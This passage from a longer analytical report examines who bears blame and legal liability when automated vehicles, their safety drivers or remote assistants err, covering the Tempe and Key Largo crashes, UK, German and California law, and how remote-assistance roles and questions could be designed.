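Still, the driver was convicted of a crime and the company was not charged. This may be because a crime is easier to prove against one person who looked away than against a company where different managers each removed a safeguard. Perhaps none of those decisions was a crime, even if together they did more to cause the death than the driver did.

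### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system, at that person's expense. This can happen without a company planning it, because people look for whoever last touched the controls.

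Elish drew on two older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the plant had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. The operators made mistakes in both accidents, but Elish argues that focusing on those mistakes obscured how the systems had made them likely.

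The Tempe crash fits her idea only partly. Uber's decisions contributed greatly to Herzberg's death, yet only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. But Vasquez had much more control than a person acting as a crumple zone would, because she could have watched the road. Uber also faced consequences, since it stopped testing on public roads for nine months. A clearer example is the Chinese safety drivers who lose license points for violations the software caused.

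Moral blame has no fixed total, so blaming Uber more doesn't require blaming Vasquez less. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully to blame. A court that divides damages, by contrast, needs shares that add up to 100%.

### When nobody seems responsible

Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can change its behavior in ways its maker did not foresee and its operator cannot correct, so blaming either would be unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

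The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people aren't responsible for harm if they couldn't predict its details. Someone who releases a tiger in a city can't predict whom it will bite, but is obviously to blame when it bites someone. Uber's managers could not have predicted the exact sequence of classifications the software made in Tempe, but they could have foreseen that unfinished software would sometimes misjudge a pedestrian and that a driver working alone would sometimes look away.

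A responsibility gap is more plausible when a company has tested carefully and supervised its staff well, but something happens that nobody could reasonably have expected. Even then, the law can make the company pay compensation without blaming it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to describe how to avoid such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and gave it two conditions:

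- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, having a person in the driver's seat is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. Uber's car failed the tracking condition, because everyone involved would have wanted it to stop for a person crossing the road and it didn't. Whether it met the tracing condition is less clear. Uber had trained Vasquez on the system's limits, but she couldn't change them, and the managers who could had no proper process for assessing the risk.

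The conditions are more useful for checking a design before anyone gets hurt than for judging a particular crash, because almost any crash looks like a failure of tracking in hindsight. The theory also has no standard for how reliable a system has to be.

### Experiments on blame

Elish's claim is partly about how people assign blame, which psychologists can test. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

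In some stories only one driver made a mistake. For example, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes. When a human and a machine shared control in these stories, participants blamed the machine less than they blamed the human.

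The second kind of story closely resembles Tempe, so the experiments support Elish's prediction about who will be blamed. They don't show that the blame is unfair, because the human in these stories did make a mistake.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers and colleagues, 2022) addresses the question of fairness more directly. Its participants blamed the driver most even though they recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, which makes the study better evidence for a moral crumple zone.

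However, people are not always lenient toward machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in similar situations. Participants blamed the automated cars more, whether the situation was easy or difficult. The leniency that Awad and colleagues found may therefore depend on having a human in the same car to blame. Neither later study directly replicates the 2020 experiments, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the findings.

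Awad and colleagues warned that juries might underreact to faulty software if they followed the same pattern. But participants in these experiments read short descriptions, whereas jurors hear days of evidence about what the company knew and how it marketed the car.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Jurors at a trial in Miami received that kind of evidence. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

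Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students. Tesla has argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

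As in the experiments, the jury blamed the driver more than the company, but it still held Tesla partly responsible. One verdict can't show how juries usually decide, but it does show that a driver's distraction doesn't always clear the manufacturer of blame.

The judge upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In September, lawyers for Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to find both that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

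Several groups support Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That reason is weak on its own, because punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, and a driver's recklessness doesn't show that the company behaved well. The foundation's claim that Tesla did nothing reprehensible is more relevant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry.

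Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million if "net" means Tesla's own share, but would not change it if "net" means the full $129 million.

### From streetcar driver to remote assistant

In Tempe and Key Largo, there was at least a driver to blame. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman worries that robotaxi companies are setting things up so that nobody is held responsible for a remote worker's mistake. Koopman argues this through a series of imaginary vehicles that follow a fixed track on a public road, where the only driving task is to stop and go at traffic lights.

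| Scenario | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1a | Sits in the vehicle and works the accelerator and brake |
| 1b | Does the same in a ride-hail car fitted with a box that steers along the track |
| 2 | Does the same from a remote center, using video |
| 3 | Presses "stop" or "go" on a touch screen instead of using pedals |
| 4 | Watches software stop and go by itself, and corrects its mistakes |
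| 5 | Does the same, and also answers when the software is unsure whether a light is red or green |
| 6a | Connects only when the software is unsure, and presses "stop" or "go" |
| 6b | Does the same, but a crash investigation finds that the button feeds into machine-learning software, which is virtually certain to obey it |
| 7 | Does exactly the same job under the title "remote assistant" |

If the person in scenario 1a mistakes a red light for green and hits someone, they are clearly responsible. Koopman argues that the same is true in every later scenario, because the person still makes the decision that sends the vehicle into the intersection. Between scenarios 6b and 7, the company changes only the job title and its public description of the work. It then claims that no driver made a mistake because the software does all the driving.

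He calls this laundering human mistakes through an AI system that cannot be held accountable. Someone hit by a careless streetcar driver can seek compensation by suing the driver's employer for negligence. If no human counts as the driver, Koopman says, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, which is harder and more expensive. *Benavides* shows that such a claim can succeed, but the appeal was still pending more than seven years after the crash.

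Koopman, who acknowledges that he isn't a lawyer, overstates the point when he describes companies as immune from negligence claims over their technology. A victim can generally also sue a company for its own carelessness, such as poor training or too few staff, but would still have to find out what happened inside the company.

His sequence also faces a logical objection, because small steps can add up to a real difference even if no single step makes one, just as a person can go bald one hair at a time. Someone who watches a vehicle continuously in scenario 4 has duties that someone who answers one question does not. But the objection doesn't apply to the move from 6b to 7, where the work doesn't change at all.

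The traffic light example also suits his argument unusually well, because once the assistant says "go," the software has little left to decide. An assistant who suggests a path around a parked van has less influence if the software then checks each meter of that path.

### The companies' reply

The companies reply that the vehicle makes the decisions, since its software can reject an assistant's advice. Waymo also objects to comparing its assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish, because its assistants do not monitor cars continuously. This is a good reason not to blame an assistant for missing a danger that the software never flagged, but a much weaker defense when an assistant responds incorrectly to a request for help.

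At the Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo testified that its vehicle is always in charge of the dynamic driving task and that human guidance is only one additional input. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman points out that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. He adds that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also one input to a computer, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He suggests that a Waymo car may effectively drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help.

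Data could settle part of this dispute. One way to measure an assistant's influence is to compare how often the car goes after each answer:

influence = P(car goes | "go") − P(car goes | "stop").

In a hypothetical example, if cars go after 98% of "go" answers and 2% of "stop" answers, the influence is 0.96, and calling the answer "advice" is misleading. At 60% and 40%, the influence is only 0.2, and the vehicle makes most of the decision. A company would have to calculate this separately for different kinds of question, using only cases in which the car waited for the answer. Waymo will not disclose how often an assistant's input changes the car's plan, so outsiders can't check its claim.

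Wrong answers have already had consequences, as with the school bus in Austin and probably the red light in San Francisco. Koopman's account of the San Francisco case is more credible because he quotes a Forbes article in which Waymo is the source for the claim that the remote operator gave an incorrect command.

### Too much blame and too little

Elish worries about people who take the blame for what they could not control, while Koopman worries about human mistakes for which nobody is held responsible. Fixing one problem carelessly could make the other worse. If the law treated every remote assistant as a driver, a worker who misread a blurry picture under time pressure might take the kind of blame Elish describes. Excusing all assistants because the software has the final say might leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible for an obvious human error.

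The streetcar example suggests a way around this. A streetcar company generally has to pay for its driver's negligence at work, so the victim's compensation doesn't depend on what the driver can afford. A robotaxi company could likewise be liable for its assistants' negligence, which would also give it a reason to train them well and design better questions. Individual punishment could then be limited to serious misconduct, such as answering without looking. This would not help a safety driver who faces prosecution or loses license points, because an employer can't serve a sentence or take the points for a worker.

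Assigning blame fairly also depends on evidence that the company usually holds, such as camera footage, software logs and the exact question a remote assistant received. In the *Benavides* case, according to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A remote assistant accused of a careless answer would need such records to show that the picture was unclear, and a victim would need them to prove that a person gave the answer.

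## What the law requires of operators and companies

When an intervention goes wrong, a regulator can penalize the company, a victim can sue for compensation, and a prosecutor can bring criminal charges. Each must prove different things, so a mistake that costs a company millions may not be a crime. Legislators wrote most traffic law for cars with a driver at the wheel, and it applies poorly to cars without one.

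Britain, Germany and California have each adapted their law to this problem. Britain's statute is very detailed, but most of it is not yet in force.

### Immunity for the person in the driver's seat

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge," a person in a position to drive but not driving. It applies only to vehicles that can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring them "with a view to immediate intervention." This excludes Level 2 cars and test cars that rely on a safety driver. The safety driver in the Tempe crash would have had no immunity under the Act, because Uber's car needed someone to watch the road.

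While the system is engaged, a user-in-charge commits no offense arising from the way the car drives. They still count as the driver for other purposes, so being drunk in that seat remains a crime. Their position changes when the car issues a "transition demand," the Act's term for a takeover request:

| Stage | Position of the user-in-charge |
|---|---|
| Before a transition demand | Immune from driving offenses |
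| During the transition period | Still immune, while the car keeps driving safely |
| After the period ends, without a takeover | Liable as the driver, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of a response |
| After taking over | Liable for their own driving |

The Act requires a transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and a transition demand that users with disabilities can perceive. It sets no number of seconds for the period, whereas UN Regulation No. 157 gives drivers at least 10. If regulators take the Act's requirement literally, they will have to plan for drivers as slow as the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment.

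Users who take over quickly also get some protection. Suppose a car drifts toward a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel a second before the collision. If the collision results from what the car did earlier, the user commits no offense unless their own driving also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances." A court would have to decide whether those circumstances include the fact that the user was reading a newspaper a few seconds earlier.

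A user who claims immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence of both will often be the car's log, which the company is likely to hold. A user who missed the deadline but argues that the car then failed to handle the situation safely needs only enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

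### Driverless trips in Britain

A trip without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, normally a company, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves the license conditions to later regulations, so it does not itself set staffing levels, qualifications or a latency limit. Running a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight would carry up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle killed someone.

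A company in a second role, the "authorised self-driving entity," is responsible for the vehicle's continuing ability to drive safely and legally. If the vehicle breaks a traffic law, the government can order this company to fix the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The government cannot impose these measures if the operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement "wholly caused" the violation, but it can then penalize the operator for that failure.

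The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they must provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the deception hid a heightened risk of an incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consented to the offense are also guilty of it.

These provisions would make it easier to prosecute the people who run a company. No one who ran Uber was prosecuted after the Tempe crash. But the provisions cover only what a company tells regulators, so Uber's decision to remove the second crew member would not have broken them if Uber had reported it truthfully.

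Investigators could also question remote staff abroad. The government can require a company to produce anyone who does paid work for it, even someone with no other connection with the UK. Prosecutors generally could not use a person's answers against them in a criminal trial, which should make it easier for an assistant to admit a mistake.

The official text, updated to June 12, 2026, marks all of these provisions as not in force. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026) reports that the Act should come fully into force from late 2027. The government brought forward the part on permits for automated passenger services to allow commercial pilots. That part took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

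The UK will restrict marketing terms for automated vehicles from January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). This may reduce the confusion that brand names cause about how much a driver has to do.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving system and approve maneuvers from a distance. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. Section 1f of the act gives them four duties:

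- Assess a maneuver that the vehicle proposes, and approve it only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the maneuver would not endanger traffic.
- Switch off the automated driving system immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- Evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own condition and take any safety measures needed.
- Contact the occupants immediately if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, and take any safety measures needed.

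Under the first duty, a supervisor who can't tell what is happening has a legal reason to withhold approval. The yes-or-no question in the Austin school bus case did not offer that option.

Section 1e requires the vehicle to check any maneuver the supervisor specifies. If the maneuver would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition. The law therefore requires the safeguard that American companies described to Senator Markey, but the check can't catch a danger that the software doesn't detect.

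Kröger and Brettin compare the rules for what happens after an automated vehicle has stopped. In Germany, the supervisor must suggest another maneuver if the stationary vehicle requests one, and the vehicle carries it out if its system accepts. Switzerland is stricter and allows only a driver at the scene to move a vehicle that can't leave a minimal risk condition by itself. This is slower, but it avoids relying on someone who sees the scene only through cameras. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only once the system or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The manufacturer decides the detailed procedure.

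German supervisors need a suitable driving license, further training and instruction from the manufacturer. The ordinance that implements the law, as adopted in 2022, also required an engineering degree or a similar technical qualification. Such a qualification could help a supervisor diagnose a faulty vehicle, but it seems unlikely to help them judge whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Kröger and Brettin also find that the rules are detailed about qualifications but describe the supervisor's field of activity only vaguely.

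The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties. Remote driving has separate rules, which Germany introduced in December 2025 for a five-year trial period.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight, but it does not apply directly to road vehicles, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Article 14 therefore gives a technical supervisor no duties today. It may affect future vehicle standards, because the European Commission must take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws.

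### California's rules for remote staff

California's DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for remote staff, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services.

A company may assign a request only to a remote assistant it has trained and certified for that type of request. The assistant must be able to immobilize the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and follow instructions from first responders. The company must explain to the DMV how it sets the number of available assistants, but the section sets no minimum ratio, unlike China's 2023 trial guidelines.

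The rules also set no maximum latency, but companies must describe their average and maximum latency and explain how they tested that their operations can cope with it. The DMV should therefore get figures that some companies did not give Markey's office, though the public may not see them.

Remote assistants need a valid driver's license, but the section does not require an American one. Companies must record which jurisdiction issued the license, which suggests that the DMV expected licenses from different jurisdictions. Waymo's staff in the Philippines therefore appear to qualify.

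The rules are stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants. Remote drivers must be enrolled in a program that notifies their employer of changes to their driving record, and those who drive heavy trucks must follow limits on working hours and take drug and alcohol tests. The section on remote assistants contains none of these conditions. A company therefore has a legal incentive to classify its staff as assistants, in addition to the public relations incentive that Koopman describes.

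California's definitions largely follow SAE's and are just as unclear about where assistance ends. They also allow a remote assistant to give a vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks," which is hard to distinguish from planning its maneuvers.

### Citations and restrictions

Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company whose vehicle appears to break a traffic law in autonomous mode. The notice doesn't carry a fine like an ordinary traffic ticket, although the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes it as a way to cite companies. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend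 or revoke its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.

The notice goes to the company, so a remote assistant does not get points on their license for the vehicle's mistake. This avoids the unfairness that Chinese safety drivers described to Chu and colleagues. The notice may not cover a Tesla under remote control, because the automated driving system is not driving at that moment. An ordinary ticket for the remote driver would fit that case better, though identifying the driver from the roadside would be difficult.

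The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates. These limits are narrower than suspending a whole permit, so a regulator may be willing to impose them even when it hesitates to shut down a service that thousands of people use. For example, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

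The DMV can declare an "imminent hazard" and restrict a company before finishing an investigation if there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury in the meantime.

Two other rules address failures that occurred during the San Francisco blackout. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. They must also direct their vehicles to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. The second rule could be hard to meet in a blackout, since a car stuck at a dark intersection may receive the order but be unable to move.

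### Negligence and product liability

California's rules leave injury claims mainly to ordinary state law. In a single lawsuit, a victim can argue that someone failed to take reasonable care (negligence), that the product was defective, or both.

| | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | The vehicle or software had a defect, and this caused the injury |
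| Example from remote assistance | The assistant answered without looking at every camera | The software acted on an answer that it should have rejected |
| Useful evidence | The video, the answer and the assistant's training record | Design documents, test results and safer alternatives |
| Who may have to pay | The assistant, and usually the employer | The manufacturer, and sometimes the seller |

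In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand described reasonable care with a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution prevents only some of the harm, *P* should be the reduction in probability.

Suppose a second assistant's opinion about a school bus costs $2 in wages and delay, and prevents one injury in every 40,000 such questions. If each injury costs $1 million, the expected benefit is $25 per question, so a company that skipped the second opinion would look careless. A second opinion on whether a cabin is clean might prevent only one injury in every 100 million questions. The expected benefit would be one cent, so the law would not require it.

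Juries rarely calculate like this, and nobody has published the real probabilities. But the formula shows why a low average error rate may not be a good defense. A company could be careful with most of its requests and still be negligent about the few types that can kill someone.

Many American courts use a similar comparison of costs and benefits to decide whether a design is defective. A screen without an "I can't tell" button might therefore support both a negligence claim and a design-defect claim. A person suing over a defective design does not have to show that the company was careless, but usually needs expert witnesses who understand the software.

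The assistant's employment status can also affect who pays. The rule that makes employers pay for their staff's negligence is weaker for independent contractors. California allows remote assistants to be contractors, so a robotaxi company might argue that an outsourcing firm should pay. The victim could reply that the company controlled how the assistant worked, because it designed the screen, the training and the questions.

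A new EU directive on product liability makes evidence easier to get. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product.

### Federal proposals in the United States

In the United States, states license drivers and handle most injury claims, while NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Remote assistants do not fit neatly into this division because they work with the vehicle's software from outside the vehicle, and sometimes from outside the country.

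On March 31, 2026, Senator Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill on remote assistance. It would set standards for assistants' locations and qualifications and for acceptable latency, and it would require companies to report on their operations. The announcement included no numerical limits, so it did not show whether the bill would ban overseas assistants or only regulate them. The bill would have to pass Congress before it could impose any legal duties.

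The reporting requirement could be the most useful of these proposals, because without knowing how often assistants intervene, it is hard to tell which limits on staffing or latency would prevent injuries.

### One mistake under three legal systems

An invented case shows how much the legal outcome depends on where a crash happens. An empty robotaxi stops because it can't tell whether a woman between two parked vans is about to cross. A remote assistant glances at the video and answers that the way is clear. The car moves off and hits the woman, breaking her leg. The same company developed the software, runs the service and employs the assistant.

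| | Britain, once the Act is in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines and restrictions** | A penalty for the company as self-driving entity or as operator | A fine for the company if its managers failed to supervise staff properly | A notice to the company, then possible limits on its fleet |
| **Lawsuits** | Against the vehicle's insurer, or the company for negligence | Against the keeper without proof of fault, its insurer, or a negligent supervisor | Against the company or assistant for negligence, or the company for a defect |
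| **Prosecution** | Possibly the assistant; managers if they hid safety information | The assistant, for negligent bodily harm | Possibly the assistant, under ordinary criminal law |
| **Apparently undecided by any court** | Whether the assistant's answer counts as controlling the vehicle | How carefully a supervisor must check the video before approving | Whether the assistant was driving |

In Britain, the company might argue that it should face no penalty as the self-driving entity because the assistant's mistake "wholly caused" the violation. That would be difficult to argue if the software should have detected the woman once she moved. The company would also have to show that it had broken a licensing requirement as the operator, which would expose it to a penalty anyway. The exception is more useful when the self-driving entity and the operator are separate companies.

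The assistant would not have a user-in-charge's immunity, because that immunity protects only someone in the vehicle. The assistant's best defense would probably be that they gave information and the vehicle controlled its own movement.

A 2018 British law might let the injured woman claim directly from the vehicle's insurer, because it covers accidents that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer could dispute whether the car was driving itself when it acted on a person's answer.

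An injured person has the simplest claim in Germany. The keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries from its operation even if nobody was careless, so the injured person doesn't have to prove whether the assistant or the software made the mistake. For driverless vehicles, this liability is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries, far more than a broken leg, for example, is likely to cost.

But the assistant is more clearly exposed to prosecution in Germany than in the other two places. Negligent bodily harm carries up to three years in prison, and the accused need not have been driving. Prosecutors can judge the assistant by the duty to approve a maneuver only when the data are good enough, and the assistant can cite the same duty in defense if the video seemed clear and the woman was out of view. The company can't be guilty of a crime, because German criminal law applies only to people.

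In California, the woman would need to prove negligence or a defect. The company must show the DMV that it can pay for injuries its vehicles cause, so collecting damages should be easier than winning the case. The DMV's definition of a driver would help the assistant, since it covers only someone in control of a vehicle that is not in autonomous mode. But the DMV wrote that definition for permits and testing, and a criminal or civil court might not follow it.

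## Designing a role that a person can perform

Operators fail for different reasons, so companies need different remedies. For example, more training won't help a remote assistant whose car never sends a request, and a clearer screen won't help a driver who has two seconds to act. Robotaxi companies appear to have published almost no trials of ways to make these jobs easier, so most of the evidence comes from trucking, airport security, hospitals and aviation.

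### Time to think

Koopman divides the remote handling of an edge case into five steps:

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The software detects the edge case and reduces the risk | The machine |
| The car calls for help over a reliable connection | The machine and the network |
| A skilled assistant is available, and urgent requests go first | The company's staffing |
| The assistant works out what is happening | The assistant, the car's cameras and the screen |
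| The assistant has the authority to act, or can reach someone who does | The company's rules and the commands the car accepts |

The first two steps come before anyone at the remote center knows there is a problem. If the software detects only 90% of edge cases, even perfect assistants can resolve at most 90% of them.

To reduce the risk, the car can enter what Koopman calls a "safe holding pattern," such as pausing or pulling over, until a person can help. This removes most of the time pressure, because an assistant who has a minute can check every camera while the car stays put. However, a stopped car may block traffic or an ambulance.

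For *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in other industries and visited robotaxi operations centers. They wrote the review for MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, with help from self-driving companies. Developers had indicated that they give remote assistance only when a car has stopped completely, but Rudin and colleagues warn that a sudden stop could be dangerous for a truck at highway speed. They suggest a "soft stop," in which the vehicle slows gradually while the remote assistant studies the scene, and the vehicle pulls over if no answer arrives in time.

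A soft stop requires the car to see far down the road. A car at 65 mph that slows at 1 m/s² during a 10-second wait, then brakes at 3 m/s², takes about 300 meters to stop, 240 of them during the wait. Braking at 3 m/s² from the start would take only 140 meters. The soft stop is therefore much better suited to a lane closure that the car knows about in advance than to a ladder lying in the road.

Cars could also request help earlier. Rudin and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots received 6 or 10 minutes' warning of a conflict with another aircraft. The pilots could adjust their course in less than a minute but preferred the longer warning because it let them wait to see whether the other aircraft would give way. But earlier warnings produce more false alarms. A remote center that received an alert for every possible problem a mile ahead would spend much of its time on problems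 that never happened.

### Keeping drivers attentive

A Level 2 car can't give its driver a minute's warning of a mistake, because it can't predict when it will make one. Carmakers usually address this with a camera facing the driver. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids have closed. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and in some models eventually slows down and stops.

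There is good evidence that such warnings change behavior. In a 2017 study of commercial truck drivers, Fitzharris and colleagues found that in-cab alarms reduced episodes of fatigue by 66% compared with recording the episodes silently. When the employer also received the alerts and followed up, the reduction was 95%. However, the study counted signs of fatigue, not crashes, and private car owners have no employer to act on the alerts.

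Drivers can also learn to respond to warnings without paying more attention to the road. In 2024 the IIHS reported on 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings, which were based on the force they applied to the steering wheel. The drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things around the first reminder. A quick tug on the wheel is less likely to stop the warnings if the system monitors the driver with a camera.

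The design of the warning matters too. Wang and colleagues cite research in which two-stage warnings improved situation awareness and reduced stress compared with a single alert. In another study they cite, warnings that combined sight, sound and vibration worked best for takeovers. Vibrating seats sped up reactions but made steering somewhat less steady.

European rules now require some of this. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU must have a distraction warning. At 50 km/h or more, it must respond when the driver has looked well away from the road, such as down at a phone, for 3.5 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, goes further, although a carmaker can ignore its tests and accept a lower score. Its protocols count looking away for 3 seconds at a time as a long distraction, and also cover phone use, drowsiness and repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds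 within half a minute. The 2026 version rewards cars that detect signs of drink or drugs, make their safety systems more sensitive when the driver is distracted, and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

In the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, so an alarm set to sound after 3 seconds of looking away would have left her about 3 seconds. That would have been very little time to look up, see Elaine Herzberg and brake. But Vasquez had also looked down for 26.5 seconds earlier in the trip. An alarm then might have changed how she drove, and a supervisor who received it could have ended the trip.

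Cameras that watch the driver are probably the best available remedy for the most obvious failure, which is a driver who isn't looking at all. However, they bring false alarms and a loss of privacy, and they wouldn't have helped the drivers in Victor's test-track experiment who hit an obstacle they were looking at.

### Planting test cases

People miss rare things partly because they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

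Airports use software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, so that screeners see weapons more often than they otherwise would and the airport learns how many they catch. If the screener flags the picture, a message appears saying it was a test. If not, the software records a miss. In later laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when the targets became rare again.

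A robotaxi company could insert recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' queue. If 1 in every 100 requests were a test, the earlier example's 1,500 requests an hour would include 15 tests, and these would take up a quarter of one assistant's time. Each of 70 assistants would get one or two per eight-hour shift. A month of round-the-clock tests would provide about 10,800 answers, enough to measure an average error rate of 2% to within 0.3 percentage points. But each assistant would have answered only about 35 tests, too few to distinguish a good assistant from a slightly careless one.

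Companies need to count the wrong answers that remote assistants give. Rudin and colleagues propose ten metrics for operations centers, but none does this directly. One tracks collisions that involve remote assistance, but it would miss the assistant's mistake in Austin, which caused no collision.

Planted cases might lead an assistant who sees something very strange to assume it is a test. They could also delay real requests, so the system should drop them when the queue builds up. Remote assistance differs from baggage screening because the car has already flagged a possible problem. Planted cases are most useful for questions where one answer is nearly always right, since assistants may start giving it automatically. They are much less suitable for safety drivers, because nobody should plant a steering error in real traffic, but drivers could practice on a closed course.

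### Asking better questions

Assistants can also give wrong answers because they are asked poor questions. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, distinguishes between a request for confirmation ("is it safe to run over whatever this thing is on the roadway?"), a choice between alternatives ("is that traffic light red or green?") and an open request for instructions. He considers the last a different job, closer to incident response, because the assistant has to produce the plan.

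The Austin question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", was a request to confirm two things at once, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. A clearer version would ask what the bus's warning lights are doing and offer three answers: flashing, off and can't tell. The car should stay where it is after "flashing" or "can't tell."

The third option would waste some time, because assistants would sometimes choose it when a closer look would have settled the question. But the company would also learn from it which scenes its cameras capture badly.

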